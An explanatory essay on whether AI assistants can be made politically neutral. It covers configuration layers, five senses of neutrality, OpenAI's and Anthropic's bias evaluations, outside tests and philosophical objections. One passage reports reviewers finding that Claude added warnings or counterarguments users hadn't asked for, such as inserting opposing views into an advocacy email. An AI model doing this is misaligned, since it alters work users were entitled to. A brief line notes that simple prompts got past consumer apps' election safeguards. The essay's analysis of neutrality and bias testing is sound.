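# Can AI systems be configured to be neutral, and how does configuration influence users?

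## How an AI system is configured and what neutrality can mean

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on language models, programs that produce text by predicting how a passage is likely to continue. An assistant's answer to a disputed question depends on both the question and the system's configuration. The configuration consists of choices that people made before the user typed anything: the text the model learned from, the answers its training rewarded, the written instructions it receives with each conversation, and the tools it can use.

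OpenAI and Anthropic both want their assistants to be politically neutral, but they describe the aim differently. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) states that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction, and adds that people can use it to explore ideas only if they trust it to be objective. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says Claude should treat opposing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. An assistant could meet one of these aims and miss the other. Whether configuration can make a system neutral therefore depends on which part of the configuration one examines and how one defines neutrality.

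### The layers of configuration

In general training, which comes first, the developer (the company that builds the model) has the model learn from an enormous body of text until it can continue almost any passage. The model is not yet an assistant, because it might follow a question about wages with an answer, a list of further questions or half a newspaper column. Frazier (2026) points out that a laboratory's choice of data may alter what its model produces, and this choice can introduce a slant unintentionally. Only the developer chooses the data, and outsiders rarely see the full list of texts. Changing that list means training the model again, which is the slowest and most expensive change of all.

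Post-training turns this text predictor into something that can hold a conversation. The developer rewards some kinds of answer, and the model shifts towards giving them. In one form of post-training, called character training, Anthropic rewards answers that come closer to traits it wrote in advance. One of those traits is answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Anthropic also has the model criticise and revise its own answers against a long statement of principles, and it released a new version of that statement on 21 January 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

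That statement, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, is public, and so is its nearest counterpart, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). Outsiders can read the intentions in them but cannot watch the training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as an interface rather than an implementation and acknowledges that the company's models do not yet fully match it. Anthropic acknowledges something similar about Claude, and says it may use some narrower guidelines in training without publishing them widely. Changing this layer takes another round of training, which only the developer can run unless it has released the model for others to modify. The documents are easier to change, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a revision of the Spec on 18 August 2026.

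The developer's system prompt is written instructions that the model reads before the conversation starts. It doesn't change the model and works only while it is in place. Anthropic, unlike most companies, publishes the prompt for its own Claude app, and has put its rules on political even-handedness in both that prompt and character training. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, stress that developers can change a system prompt quickly because they only have to edit text. Their example is Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI. On 9 July 2025, xAI deleted a line that encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. On 12 July it restored a similar line, and on 15 July it added another telling Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. OpenAI can insert system messages that neither its business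 customers nor their users know about, but has pledged never to use them to deliberately compromise objectivity in ChatGPT.

A deployer is a company or person who builds a product on a developer's model, such as a shop with an automated help desk. (OpenAI calls deployers "developers", and Anthropic calls them "operators".) Deployers write their own instructions for the model and can change them at any time, and users normally don't see them. Deployers have wide latitude. In one of OpenAI's worked examples, a deployer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, a user asks what it believes, and the approved reply states its opposition plainly and gives reasons. OpenAI acknowledges that this user may not know that the usual objectivity has been overridden. Anthropic likewise lets operators adjust or restrict what Claude does, provided they do not turn it against users'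 basic interests.

Users have their own layer of configuration, which includes settings such as a preferred tone, standing instructions, and memory, the facts that a product stores from earlier conversations. Users can generally see and edit all of this, though a remark from months ago may still shape answers after they have forgotten making it. Neumann and colleagues observe that these settings rank below instructions that users can neither inspect nor modify. In ChatGPT, OpenAI lets personalisation change only the lowest tier of behaviour, which includes style but not objectivity. However, the assistant should generally fulfil an explicit request for a one-sided answer.

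Search tools are the last part of the configuration to take effect. The developer or deployer decides in advance whether the model can search and which engine it uses, but the model retrieves pages only after the user asks a question. Those who write the pages and those who rank them then have some control over the answer. Users may see links to the sources used in an answer but not the sources the engine left out, and the results can change from day to day. OpenAI excluded web search from its measurement of political bias because separate systems handle retrieval and the choice of sources.

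When instructions from different layers conflict, the order of authority differs from the order in which the layers act. OpenAI ranks its fixed rules first, followed by its system messages, the deployer's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. Anthropic ranks itself, operators and users in roughly that order, with exceptions that protect users. Both companies treat the text of a web page as information rather than instructions, although a page can still change an answer by supplying facts for it. General training has no rank because it contains no instructions, but it determines whatever the instructions leave open, including much of an answer's emphasis and wording.

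### Goals and defaults

A configured goal is an outcome that someone has told or trained the system to bring about in the user, such as a changed opinion, a purchase, or another half hour in the app. A default behaviour is what the system does when nobody has asked for anything else.

OpenAI lets a shop instruct the model to steer customers towards the shop's own products, but it forbids its models to pursue sales on OpenAI's behalf. In its example, a user on the free plan who is short of money wonders about upgrading, and the approved reply is that the free plan may still serve them well. OpenAI describes defaults as best guesses at what people want when they haven't said, which users and deployers can override. Defaults include the length and tone of a reply, the order of its arguments and holding back from political verdicts.

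A company may choose a default for its own reasons, such as a cautious tone to avoid bad press, without giving the system any goal concerning the user. Post-training can make defaults and goals harder to tell apart. If the people rating answers reward the ones they enjoy, the model learns to please, and one can describe the result either as a default of agreeable answers or as a goal of pleasing the user. The distinction is still useful because a default can change users' opinions without anyone intending it, and a ban on persuasive goals would not cover such defaults.

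### Five senses of neutrality

The most demanding sense of neutrality is having no effect on beliefs, so that the user holds the same opinion with the same confidence before and after the answer. Nobody can tell whether an answer meets this standard just by reading it. Almost any informative answer risks failing, since a person who learns something relevant may rightly change their mind. Developers tend to promise less. OpenAI wants its assistant to support users' explorations without *attempting* to influence their conclusions, which leaves open whether its answers influence them anyway.

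In one sense, an AI system is neutral if its wording states no opinion. Anthropic asks Claude for "professional reticence" on issues such as abortion, so that it discusses the arguments without giving any view of its own. This sense of neutrality is the easiest to check, but it is rather weak, because a system can withhold its opinion and still give one side better arguments, kinder vocabulary or the last word.

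Even-handedness means treating opposing requests alike, so testing it takes two requests. If one user wants an essay defending a policy and another wants an essay attacking it, both should get work of the same depth and quality. Anthropic's example of a failure is a response with three detailed paragraphs for one position and bullet points for the other. Two pieces of propaganda would pass this test if they were equally fierce.

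Equal approval defines neutrality by how the audience judges an answer. An answer is neutral in this sense when opposing sides approve of it at the same rate and that rate is as high as possible. Without the second condition, an answer that everyone disapproved of would count as neutral.

Being accurate whoever benefits means following the evidence even when it favours one party. On factual questions, OpenAI tells its assistant to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support, and it warns against false neutrality where no valid opposing view exists. Accuracy can conflict with equal approval, because a correct answer may please one side and annoy the other. Some questions also can't be settled by data, such as how much a low earner's pay should weigh against a small firm's survival, and somebody has to decide which questions are open in this way. OpenAI has its assistant describe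 the perspectives on legalising euthanasia without taking a stance, but state clearly that slavery is wrong. Most people would agree with this distinction, but it is still a moral judgement.

The developers' definitions of bias combine several of these senses, so two companies can both report low bias and mean different things by it.

### One question under four set-ups

Suppose users ask the same model "Should the minimum wage rise?" four times, and only the configuration differs. The answers here are invented for illustration.

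The bare set-up has no system prompt, user profile or search, so training alone shapes the reply. Here is an invented reply to a question about raising the minimum wage: "A moderate rise would help many low-paid workers, and many studies find that moderate rises lead to few job losses. Large rises carry more risk, especially where wages are low. On balance, a moderate rise seems sensible."

Next, the system prompt includes an instruction to be balanced. Here is an invented answer: "Supporters say a rise would lift low earners' pay and reduce their reliance on benefits. Opponents say some employers would cut hours or jobs, or raise prices. Studies differ on how many jobs are at risk, and much depends on the size of the rise and on local wages. The choice also depends on how you weigh higher pay against those risks."

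A campaign group then deploys the model and instructs it to persuade users to support a rise. In this invented example, the model answers, "Yes. Nobody who works full time should need benefits to pay the rent. Higher pay keeps staff in their jobs and puts money into local shops. Forecasts of mass job losses have been wrong before. Write to your representative today."

The last set-up has no such instruction, but the user's profile describes a conservative who dislikes regulation. Here is an invented answer: "You have good reason to be wary. A legal minimum wage puts the cost on employers, and small firms may respond by cutting hours. Supporters point to higher pay for low earners, but tax credits could achieve that without a mandate."

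| Set-up | No effect on beliefs | No opinion stated | Opposing requests alike | Equal approval | Accurate whoever benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | Unknown | Fails | Unknown without a mirrored request | Probably fails | Mostly meets |
| Told to be balanced | Unknown | Meets | Probably meets | May meet | Meets |
| Told to persuade | Fails if it works | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails by omission |
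| Profile with a political side | Unknown | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails by omission |

The first column is mostly blank because an answer's effect cannot be judged from its text. The balanced reply may influence someone who had never thought about shorter hours. The campaign's reply has a configured goal but may leave the user's beliefs unchanged. Nobody gave the model a goal for the bare reply, so the verdict it contains is a default.

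The accuracy of the campaign's reply is hard to judge because each factual claim in it is defensible, and the problem is what it leaves out. OpenAI counts deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding as a form of lying, but lets deployers override this rule with an explicit instruction.

With the profile, a user on the left would presumably get an answer with the opposite slant to the conservative's, and each might be happy with their own. But equal approval requires both sides to judge the same answer. The conservative's reply also fails OpenAI's standard for ChatGPT, under which a profile should not override objectivity. A one-sided answer would have been right if the same user had asked outright for the conservative case. Even the balanced reply might not win equal approval, because a supporter of the rise who thinks the job-loss argument is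 weak could object to giving it equal space.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a user's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is whether the system deserves it. Anthropic wants Claude to be unbiased and to be seen as fair and trustworthy across the political spectrum, but a company could build a system that is seen this way and is still biased. The conservative user in the example may trust the assistant more because it agreed with them, while having less reason to. Someone who wanted a direct answer may trust the balanced reply less, although nothing in it misled them. A survey can measure trust, but judging trustworthiness requires examining what the system does, including what it tells people with opposing views.

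## The case that neutrality can be trained, prompted and measured

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tested what their assistants tell people with opposing views, and their case for neutral AI rests largely on the results. They treat neutrality as a matter of behaviour. A company can describe how a neutral assistant behaves, reward that behaviour in training, repeat the rules in a system prompt, and test whether each new model does better than the last. It can do all this without settling whether a language model holds political views.

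Neither company claims that its models are perfectly neutral. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes that no provider's model is fully balanced in every reply. He also points to outside work in Anthropic's favour, including a study by the conservative Manhattan Institute that found Claude less biased than most rival models. The companies claim that political bias is small, measurable and shrinking.

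### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI aims to keep ChatGPT objective by default, with the user in control. To test this, it wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics drawn from US party platforms and cultural disputes, such as those over parenting and gender roles. Each topic has five versions: charged liberal, mildly liberal, neutral, mildly conservative and charged conservative. In the neutral prompt on the southern border, the user asks how the border affects security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In one charged version, the user complains of "racist border militarization", and in the other, the user says the country is being invaded. The model may match the user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and facts should stay the same across all five.

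OpenAI then identified five patterns of bias in the answers. A model may dismiss the user's view, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes (user invalidation), or amplify the user's stance (user escalation). It may present a political opinion as its own (personal political expression). It may emphasize one side when several legitimate views exist and the user didn't ask for just one (asymmetric coverage). Or it may decline to discuss a political question without a good reason (political refusal).

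A grader model, GPT-5 thinking, scores every answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate objectivity and used them to check the grader. Even these answers score above zero, so a model can't realistically reach zero.

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models stayed close to objective when prompts were neutral or mildly slanted, but showed moderate bias when the wording was charged. Charged liberal prompts produced more bias than charged conservative ones. The most common faults were stating opinions, covering only one side and escalating, while refusals and invalidation were rare. This breakdown is more useful to developers than a general complaint of bias because it identifies specific behaviors they can train a model to stop, such as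 presenting opinions as its own.

Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objects that OpenAI never defines bias and that its five categories describe how ChatGPT behaves. The categories do describe behaviour, but that is what OpenAI set out to measure. A more serious gap is that none of them covers factual accuracy, so an answer could avoid all five faults and still get the number of border crossings wrong.

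### What 0.01% of responses means

OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses show any sign of political bias. That total includes recipes, cover letters and spreadsheet formulas, which rarely give a model an opportunity to be politically biased.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of ChatGPT's responses were political. Out of a million responses, 20,000 would be political and, at the published rate of 0.01%, 100 would be biased. If all 100 were political, the rate of bias among political responses would be 0.5%, which is still low but fifty times the published rate.

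Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% concerned elections or voting. If ChatGPT's traffic had the same mix, OpenAI's ceiling on biased responses would equal about 0.17% of political responses. If all the bias fell on election questions, it would equal about 2% of the responses to those questions.

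The mix of conversations also changes over time. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of US conversations were political on Election Day. An unchanged model that slanted one political answer in 200 would therefore show bias in about 0.03% of all its answers in the earlier week and 0.05% on Election Day. OpenAI acknowledges that its low figure reflects both the rarity of slanted questions and the model's robustness. A rate for political responses alone would separate these two effects.

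In Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet*, OpenAI's researchers say the public probably perceives more bias than they measured. The denominator may also help explain this, because someone who often argues about politics with ChatGPT sees a very different mix of answers from the average user.

### Anthropic's traits and paired prompts

Anthropic starts from a list of ideal behaviours. Claude should hold back its own opinions, be accurate and thorough, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. When asked, it should be able to make the best case for most viewpoints. Anthropic's standard for this is the Ideological Turing Test. A description of a political position passes if the people who hold that position would recognise and support the description.

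Anthropic writes its character-training traits in the first person, as if by Claude. In one, Claude commits to explaining different perspectives with nuance and not defending only liberal or only conservative positions. In another, it declines to produce rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views. Training can affect Claude's behaviour even when a deployer leaves out Anthropic's system prompt. Anthropic says the prompt isn't foolproof but can make a substantial difference. This has some outside support. According to Harrison (2025), Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors found that a small change of prompt made many models more neutral.

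Another trait concerns respect for traditional values and institutions. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* takes it as a sign that Anthropic is adapting Claude to current political demands in the US, where a July 2025 executive order targeted "woke" AI in government. The full trait also mentions progressive viewpoints, and Anthropic says it has trained on such traits since early 2024, before the order. But Anthropic revises the traits regularly, so the early start doesn't rule out later political pressure.

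To measure the result, Anthropic uses paired prompts, such as requests to argue for Democratic and for Republican healthcare policy. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine types of task, including essays, stories, jokes and assessments of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades each pair of answers for even-handedness, including the strength of their evidence. It compares the two answers with each other, so nobody has to write a neutral answer in advance.

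| Model | Developer | Even-handedness | Ran with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic regards the top four as roughly level. Llama 4's score shows that a major developer's model can do badly on the test.

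Two further measures cover other forms of bias. The first is how often an answer acknowledges the opposing view, for example with a sentence beginning "although". Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its answers, Sonnet 4.5 in 35% (Anthropic first published 28%, then corrected the figure), Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. The second is how often a model declines to discuss politics. Llama 4 refused 9% of requests, Opus 4.1 5%, Sonnet 4.5 3% and Grok 4 almost none.

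### Results and changes in 2026

Anthropic has kept publishing scores, and its system cards, the long technical documents that accompany new models, now have a section on political bias, as in the card for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), from April, gives 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. By October the figure was 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which also refused fewer requests, according to Financial Express' *Claude will answer ‘Where do I vote?’ and deliver election results* (2026). On this measure, failures fell from about one pair in 20 to one in 100 within a year. That is real progress, but the test can now register almost no further improvement.

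OpenAI has published less. Its researchers told Axios in 2025 that more results would follow in the coming months. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), which the company updated on 20 October, repeats the commitment to objectivity and refers to the 2025 evaluation. It gives no newer score, so it doesn't show whether later models kept GPT-5's improvement.

Anthropic's April update also covers tests of how Claude handles election-related requests. In one, the company sent Claude 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as help with campaign material. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. In longer simulated conversations, where the user tried to enlist Claude in an influence operation, Opus responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 90%. These results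 concern misuse, so a model could do well on them and still slant its answers to ordinary questions.

More importantly, Anthropic brought in outside reviewers. The Foundation for American Innovation found that Sonnet 4.5, which scored 94% on Anthropic's own even-handedness test, was more likely to soften arguments for right-leaning positions. Both findings can be true, because the score measures how many pairs fail, not which side got the worse answer. The softening may also have been too slight for the grader to fail a pair.

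Two other reviewers, the Future of Free Speech and the Collective Intelligence Project, found that Claude rarely refused but sometimes added warnings or counterarguments that users hadn't asked for. For example, it might insert the opposing view into an email supporting a cause. This raises Claude's score on Anthropic's measure of opposing perspectives, so a higher score is not always better. Anthropic says it is working on both problems.

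### Can the tests be trusted?

Both companies have language models grade other models, and a slanted grader might rate slanted answers as even-handed. Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against other models. GPT-5 agreed with it about whether a pair was even-handed 92% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed 94% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 also scored two competitors' models above both Claude models, so it doesn't seem to have simply favoured Claude models.

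Still, 92% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because most pairs pass and even careless graders would often agree. If two graders each passed nine pairs in ten at random, they would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 for pairs both pass, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for pairs both fail). Agreement also can't reveal a slant that the graders share, which is a real possibility if they learned from similar text. The human figure is hard to interpret too, because a Democrat and a Republican who disagree about a pair may be inconsistent, or each may have noticed something the other missed. A test based on equal approval would treat their disagreement as evidence about the answers.

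Anthropic reports in an appendix that it had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts, and that GPT-5's even-handedness scores differed most from Claude's for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one answer was polite but never did the task, or one side's argument was visibly better made. The graders apparently disagreed about how strict to be, not about which party deserved better treatment. Shen, Appel and colleagues (2025) released the test's prompts in *Political Even-handedness Evaluation V1*, so outsiders can examine this themselves.

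The comparison between companies is weaker than the comparison between graders because the models ran under different conditions. Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. It also had Grok reason at length before answering, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran on low reasoning settings. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness, so a suitable one might have narrowed GPT-5's gap with Claude. Gemini came first without a system prompt, so a model doesn't always need one to score well. The table ranks six configurations rather than the models alone, and a fairer test would run each model both with and without a system prompt.

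Anthropic's test also stops after one reply, although real users push back. The company Vetto tested neutrality over conversations of 26 to 30 messages, with one model playing the user and four others judging. On a single attempt, Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 57%, GPT-5.5 34% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30%. This is one company's benchmark with its own pass mark, so the percentages aren't comparable with Anthropic's. Still, the rankings differ, since an earlier Gemini model led Anthropic's table and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last in Vetto's. Developers could fairly reply that Vetto's test shows neutrality can be measured in long conversations too, but a high score on single replies is weak evidence that a model will still be neutral thirty messages in.

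Both companies began with American politics. OpenAI says early results suggest that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions. Independent evidence from Sweden lends some support to the developers' case that models can be made neutral. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a test in which six models wrote about 148,000 texts on 107 political issues before the Swedish election. The texts didn't clearly favour any parliamentary party. Most of the models landed near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. The middle is also a political position, and it differs between Sweden and the US.

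Other slants are unrelated to party. The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Meta's platforms, tested models from five developers. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reports that the models were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. Paired Democratic and Republican requests would not detect this slant.

OpenAI's decision to leave out web search is defensible if the aim is to test the model alone, but users receive the model and the search results together. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a Forum AI study that put more than 3,100 news questions to four chatbots. In that study, 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained a factual error. The 90% figure combines all three kinds of failure, so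 it does not measure how often the answers were biased.

The developers have responded in part by choosing some sources themselves. ChatGPT and Claude now take official voting information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that collects it from state and local sources. This should help someone find a polling station, but it helps less with comparing two candidates' records. Anthropic has also tested whether Claude searches when people ask about the midterms, though not whether the results it finds are slanted. Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 searched 95% of the time.

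Finally, Anthropic's standards for political answers apply only on its own platforms, and deployers may set their own elsewhere. The developers consider this part of the design, because a campaign's writing tool should be able to argue for the campaign. But someone talking to Claude through another company's app has no assurance that a score of 99% applies there.

### Serving both sides and choosing between them

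A model can do well on paired prompts and still show a strong preference when forced to choose. Convovo, a research and design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, told models to name one candidate, without hedging, in nearly 500 congressional and governors' races in 2026. It used the API, which connects other companies' software to a model. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92%.

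The results of a Washington Post test the same year also differed widely from the paired-prompt scores. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 43%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* adds that the newspaper asked for 30-word answers. Such a short limit encourages a model to pick a side, but Gemini's result shows that a model can present both sides in 30 words.

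These findings are compatible with the paired-prompt scores because the tasks are different. In most paired prompts, the user picks the side and the model argues for it. A model can do this equally well for both sides and still favor one when the user demands a choice, because it then has to pick a side itself and relies on tendencies left by its training.

A slight lean can also produce a lopsided result, because language models choose words by probability. If a model assigned a 55% probability to the Democrat's name and 45% to the Republican's in every race (invented figures), and always printed the likelier name, it would choose the Democrat every time, even though its essays for the two candidates might be equally good. A figure like 97% therefore shows that the lean is consistent, but not how strong it is. The real process was more complicated, since the models searched the web before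 choosing. ChatGPT searched more often for healthcare and abortion, and Grok for immigration, taxes and crime.

The developers configure their assistants not to choose. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to answer when asked Convovo's question directly, and OpenAI argued that the API test doesn't reflect what ChatGPT's users experience. Princeton researchers found similar behaviour in the accounts of 160 ChatGPT users just before the midterms. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers about how to vote, though answers leaned slightly towards the user's own side when ChatGPT's memory was on. But CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that in a repeat about a week after the election, ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616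 answers, and most of those 34 favoured Democrats. Parikh also says that simple prompts could get past the consumer apps' safeguards.

In Anthropic's September sample, only about 0.01% of US conversations included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. But Anthropic later found that users were much more likely to want help deciding in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters probably know least about these contests, so a small political lean in the model could matter more.

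Parikh is more concerned about general conversations, where a user might ask which issues matter most in a race or which candidate has the stronger position on one. In his tests, ChatGPT searched more often for Democratic candidates and sometimes overlooked their Republican opponents. Paired prompts are poorly suited to catching this because each request already names the topic and usually the side, leaving the model little to select.

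## The case that neutrality is impossible but can be approximated

A score of 99% for even-handedness shows how often a model met Anthropic's standard, so anyone who rejects the standard can reject the score. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that any standard would have this problem because it would favour somebody. The paper still recommends that developers approximate neutrality and proposes eight ways to do so, each with a trade-off.

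### Why complete neutrality is out of reach

Fisher and colleagues use "neutrality" to mean not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They first argue that an answer that seems neutral in one culture or ideology can seem biased in another, and that nobody judges from outside every culture and ideology. The ideal of neutrality also has political content. Someone who wants an assistant to treat opposing views with equal respect already values tolerance and civility, and some political movements value neither.

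An assistant that always landed halfway between two parties would be agreeing with the moderates. Staying silent isn't neutral either, because when one side of a dispute is stronger, silence tends to help that side.

Fisher and colleagues doubt that anyone could confirm that an answer was neutral, even if a developer did produce one. Judging the answer by its consequences would require knowing what people will do after reading it, and judging it by the developer's intentions would require knowing what the developer was thinking.

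They also point to technical obstacles. The training text and the people who rate answers can introduce a slant, often unintentionally, and so can what users write in a conversation. Because models choose words partly by chance, a model that is neutral on average could still give a particular user a slanted answer.

The technical obstacles show that removing bias is hard, but they only weakly support the claim that neutrality is impossible. Better methods may make bias easier to remove, as the developers' improving scores suggest. The argument about judges would hold however much training improved. But Fisher and colleagues concede that narrower kinds of neutrality may be possible for people who accept values such as tolerance. They rule out an assistant that everyone must regard as neutral, including people who reject those values. This conclusion is more modest than their title suggests,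 and most developers could probably accept it.

### Raz on degrees and baselines

Fisher and colleagues base their optimism on the philosopher Joseph Raz's claim that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". If he was right, an assistant can be more or less neutral even though it can't be completely so. The quotation comes from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), which also has a section called "The Impossibility of Strict Political Neutrality". But Raz was asking whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life, and he didn't think it should try. Wall, in *The legacy of Joseph Raz*, describes him as combining liberalism with the view that a state has a duty to promote its subjects' good.

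For Raz, being neutral between two parties means helping or hindering them equally, and doing so because the effect is equal. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) describes the example Raz used to show how hard this is. Uruguay had no ties with either Somalia or Ethiopia when the two were at war. Suppose it could have supplied both with a useful commodity that only one of them lacked. Supplying it would help that country, but if withholding help counts as hindering, Uruguay was already hindering that country by doing nothing. Whether Uruguay was neutral depends on the baseline, the situation to which we compare its conduct. Raz held that there are always several baselines and no rational grounds for preferring one.

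An AI assistant has difficulty being neutral between a famous incumbent and an obscure challenger. If it writes a paragraph about each, it treats them alike but helps the challenger more, because voters knew nothing about the challenger. If it declines to discuss the election, it leaves the incumbent's advantage in place.

The legal theorist Wojciech Sadurski replied that the parties' rational expectations are the baseline. Neither country had gone to war counting on Uruguay, so Uruguay hindered neither by staying out. Iwasa answered that expectations vary with people's assumptions, even in the same circumstances. The objection seems fair for AI assistants, which are too new for voters to share settled expectations of them.

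Iwasa reads Raz as claiming that neutrality can't even be approximated, which seems to contradict the words Fisher and colleagues quote from him. The two claims are compatible if degrees of neutrality depend on a baseline. People who agree on a baseline can compare how far two answers depart from it, but without that agreement "more neutral" has no fixed meaning. So Raz offers less support for approximation than the quotation suggests. A developer can still choose and announce a baseline, but needs a reason other than neutrality for choosing it.

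### Nineteen models on 3,991 political figures

The baseline problem shows up when models from different countries describe the same people. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 3,991 politically relevant people, in up to six languages. They asked each model to tell them about a person, without mentioning politics or ratings. Then, in a new conversation, they asked the same model to rate how positively its description portrayed the person, on a five-point scale. Finally, they labelled each person with causes the person supported or opposed, such as the European Union, and compared the average ratings for each cause.

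The ratings varied with the model's region of origin and the language of the question. Western models gave relatively favourable ratings to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, while Russian models gave them to people associated with nationalisation and traditional morality. The gap was especially clear between American models working in English and Chinese models working in Chinese. According to the 2024 preprint by Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, the American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably, while the Chinese models were mostly more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Readers in Washington and Beijing could therefore disagree about which set of descriptions was neutral and which was propaganda.

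Models from the same country differed too. Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with inclusion and sustainability, and xAI's Grok to people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. On this measure, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini. In Convovo's later test, however, OpenAI's model nearly always chose Democrats and Grok nearly always chose Republicans. Convovo tested newer models on a different task, but the contrast suggests that even a ranking of models from left to right depends on what one measures.

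*AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Tijl De Bie, one of the study's researchers, as saying that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved". The study doesn't prove this, because its comparisons assume no neutral position and so could not have found one. Models could also disagree about a politician even if there were a neutral way to describe him. The study does show that a company can't establish its model's neutrality by pointing out that the model's answers seem normal in the company's own country.

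The researchers didn't identify what caused the differences, and language and region are hard to separate because a Russian company is likely to train on more Russian text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for one cause in *State media control influences large language models*. Across six studies, they found that governments' control of the media already affects models' output through the training data, so a developer might import a government's slant without sharing its politics.

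### Eight approximations and their costs

Fisher and colleagues sort their approximations of neutrality by scale. Some apply to a single answer, some to a system's behaviour across many answers, and one to all the AI systems people use.

Refusal is the simplest way to approximate neutrality. The model declines the question, so it favours no view in that answer, and the user can see that it declined. But the user learns nothing, which could be harmful if, say, a member of a minority is asking about their legal rights. Refusals can also create a bias if a model refuses one party's questions more often than the other's. Iwasa uses a numerical example to show why this kind of neutrality is unsatisfying. Suppose three citizens want −4, 1 and 6 units of some good. No quantity is equally far from all three wishes. A government could make the distances proportionally close by supplying 1,000 units,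 which misses the wishes by 1,004, 999 and 994, but nobody wants that many.

With avoidance, the model gives related information without answering the question. If a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools, it might state the ages of the pupils. This is a little more useful than refusal but more confusing. It can also introduce a slant by accident, because a user who is told that schools currently get 30% may take that figure as a recommendation.

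Reasonable pluralism, an idea Fisher and colleagues take from the philosopher John Rawls, means presenting every reasonable view. It gives users the most information, but somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and Rawls deliberately left that word vague. The answers also tend to be long, and a weak position can look stronger when it gets as much space as a well-supported one.

Alternatively, a model can take a side and label its answer as slanted, which Fisher and colleagues call output transparency. The label helps users interpret the answer but doesn't remove the slant, and in the researchers' own experiments, biased models could still influence people who knew about the bias. System transparency, in which the developer documents the whole system's leanings and their likely sources, has the same weakness, though it lets users choose a system that shares their views or one that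 challenges them.

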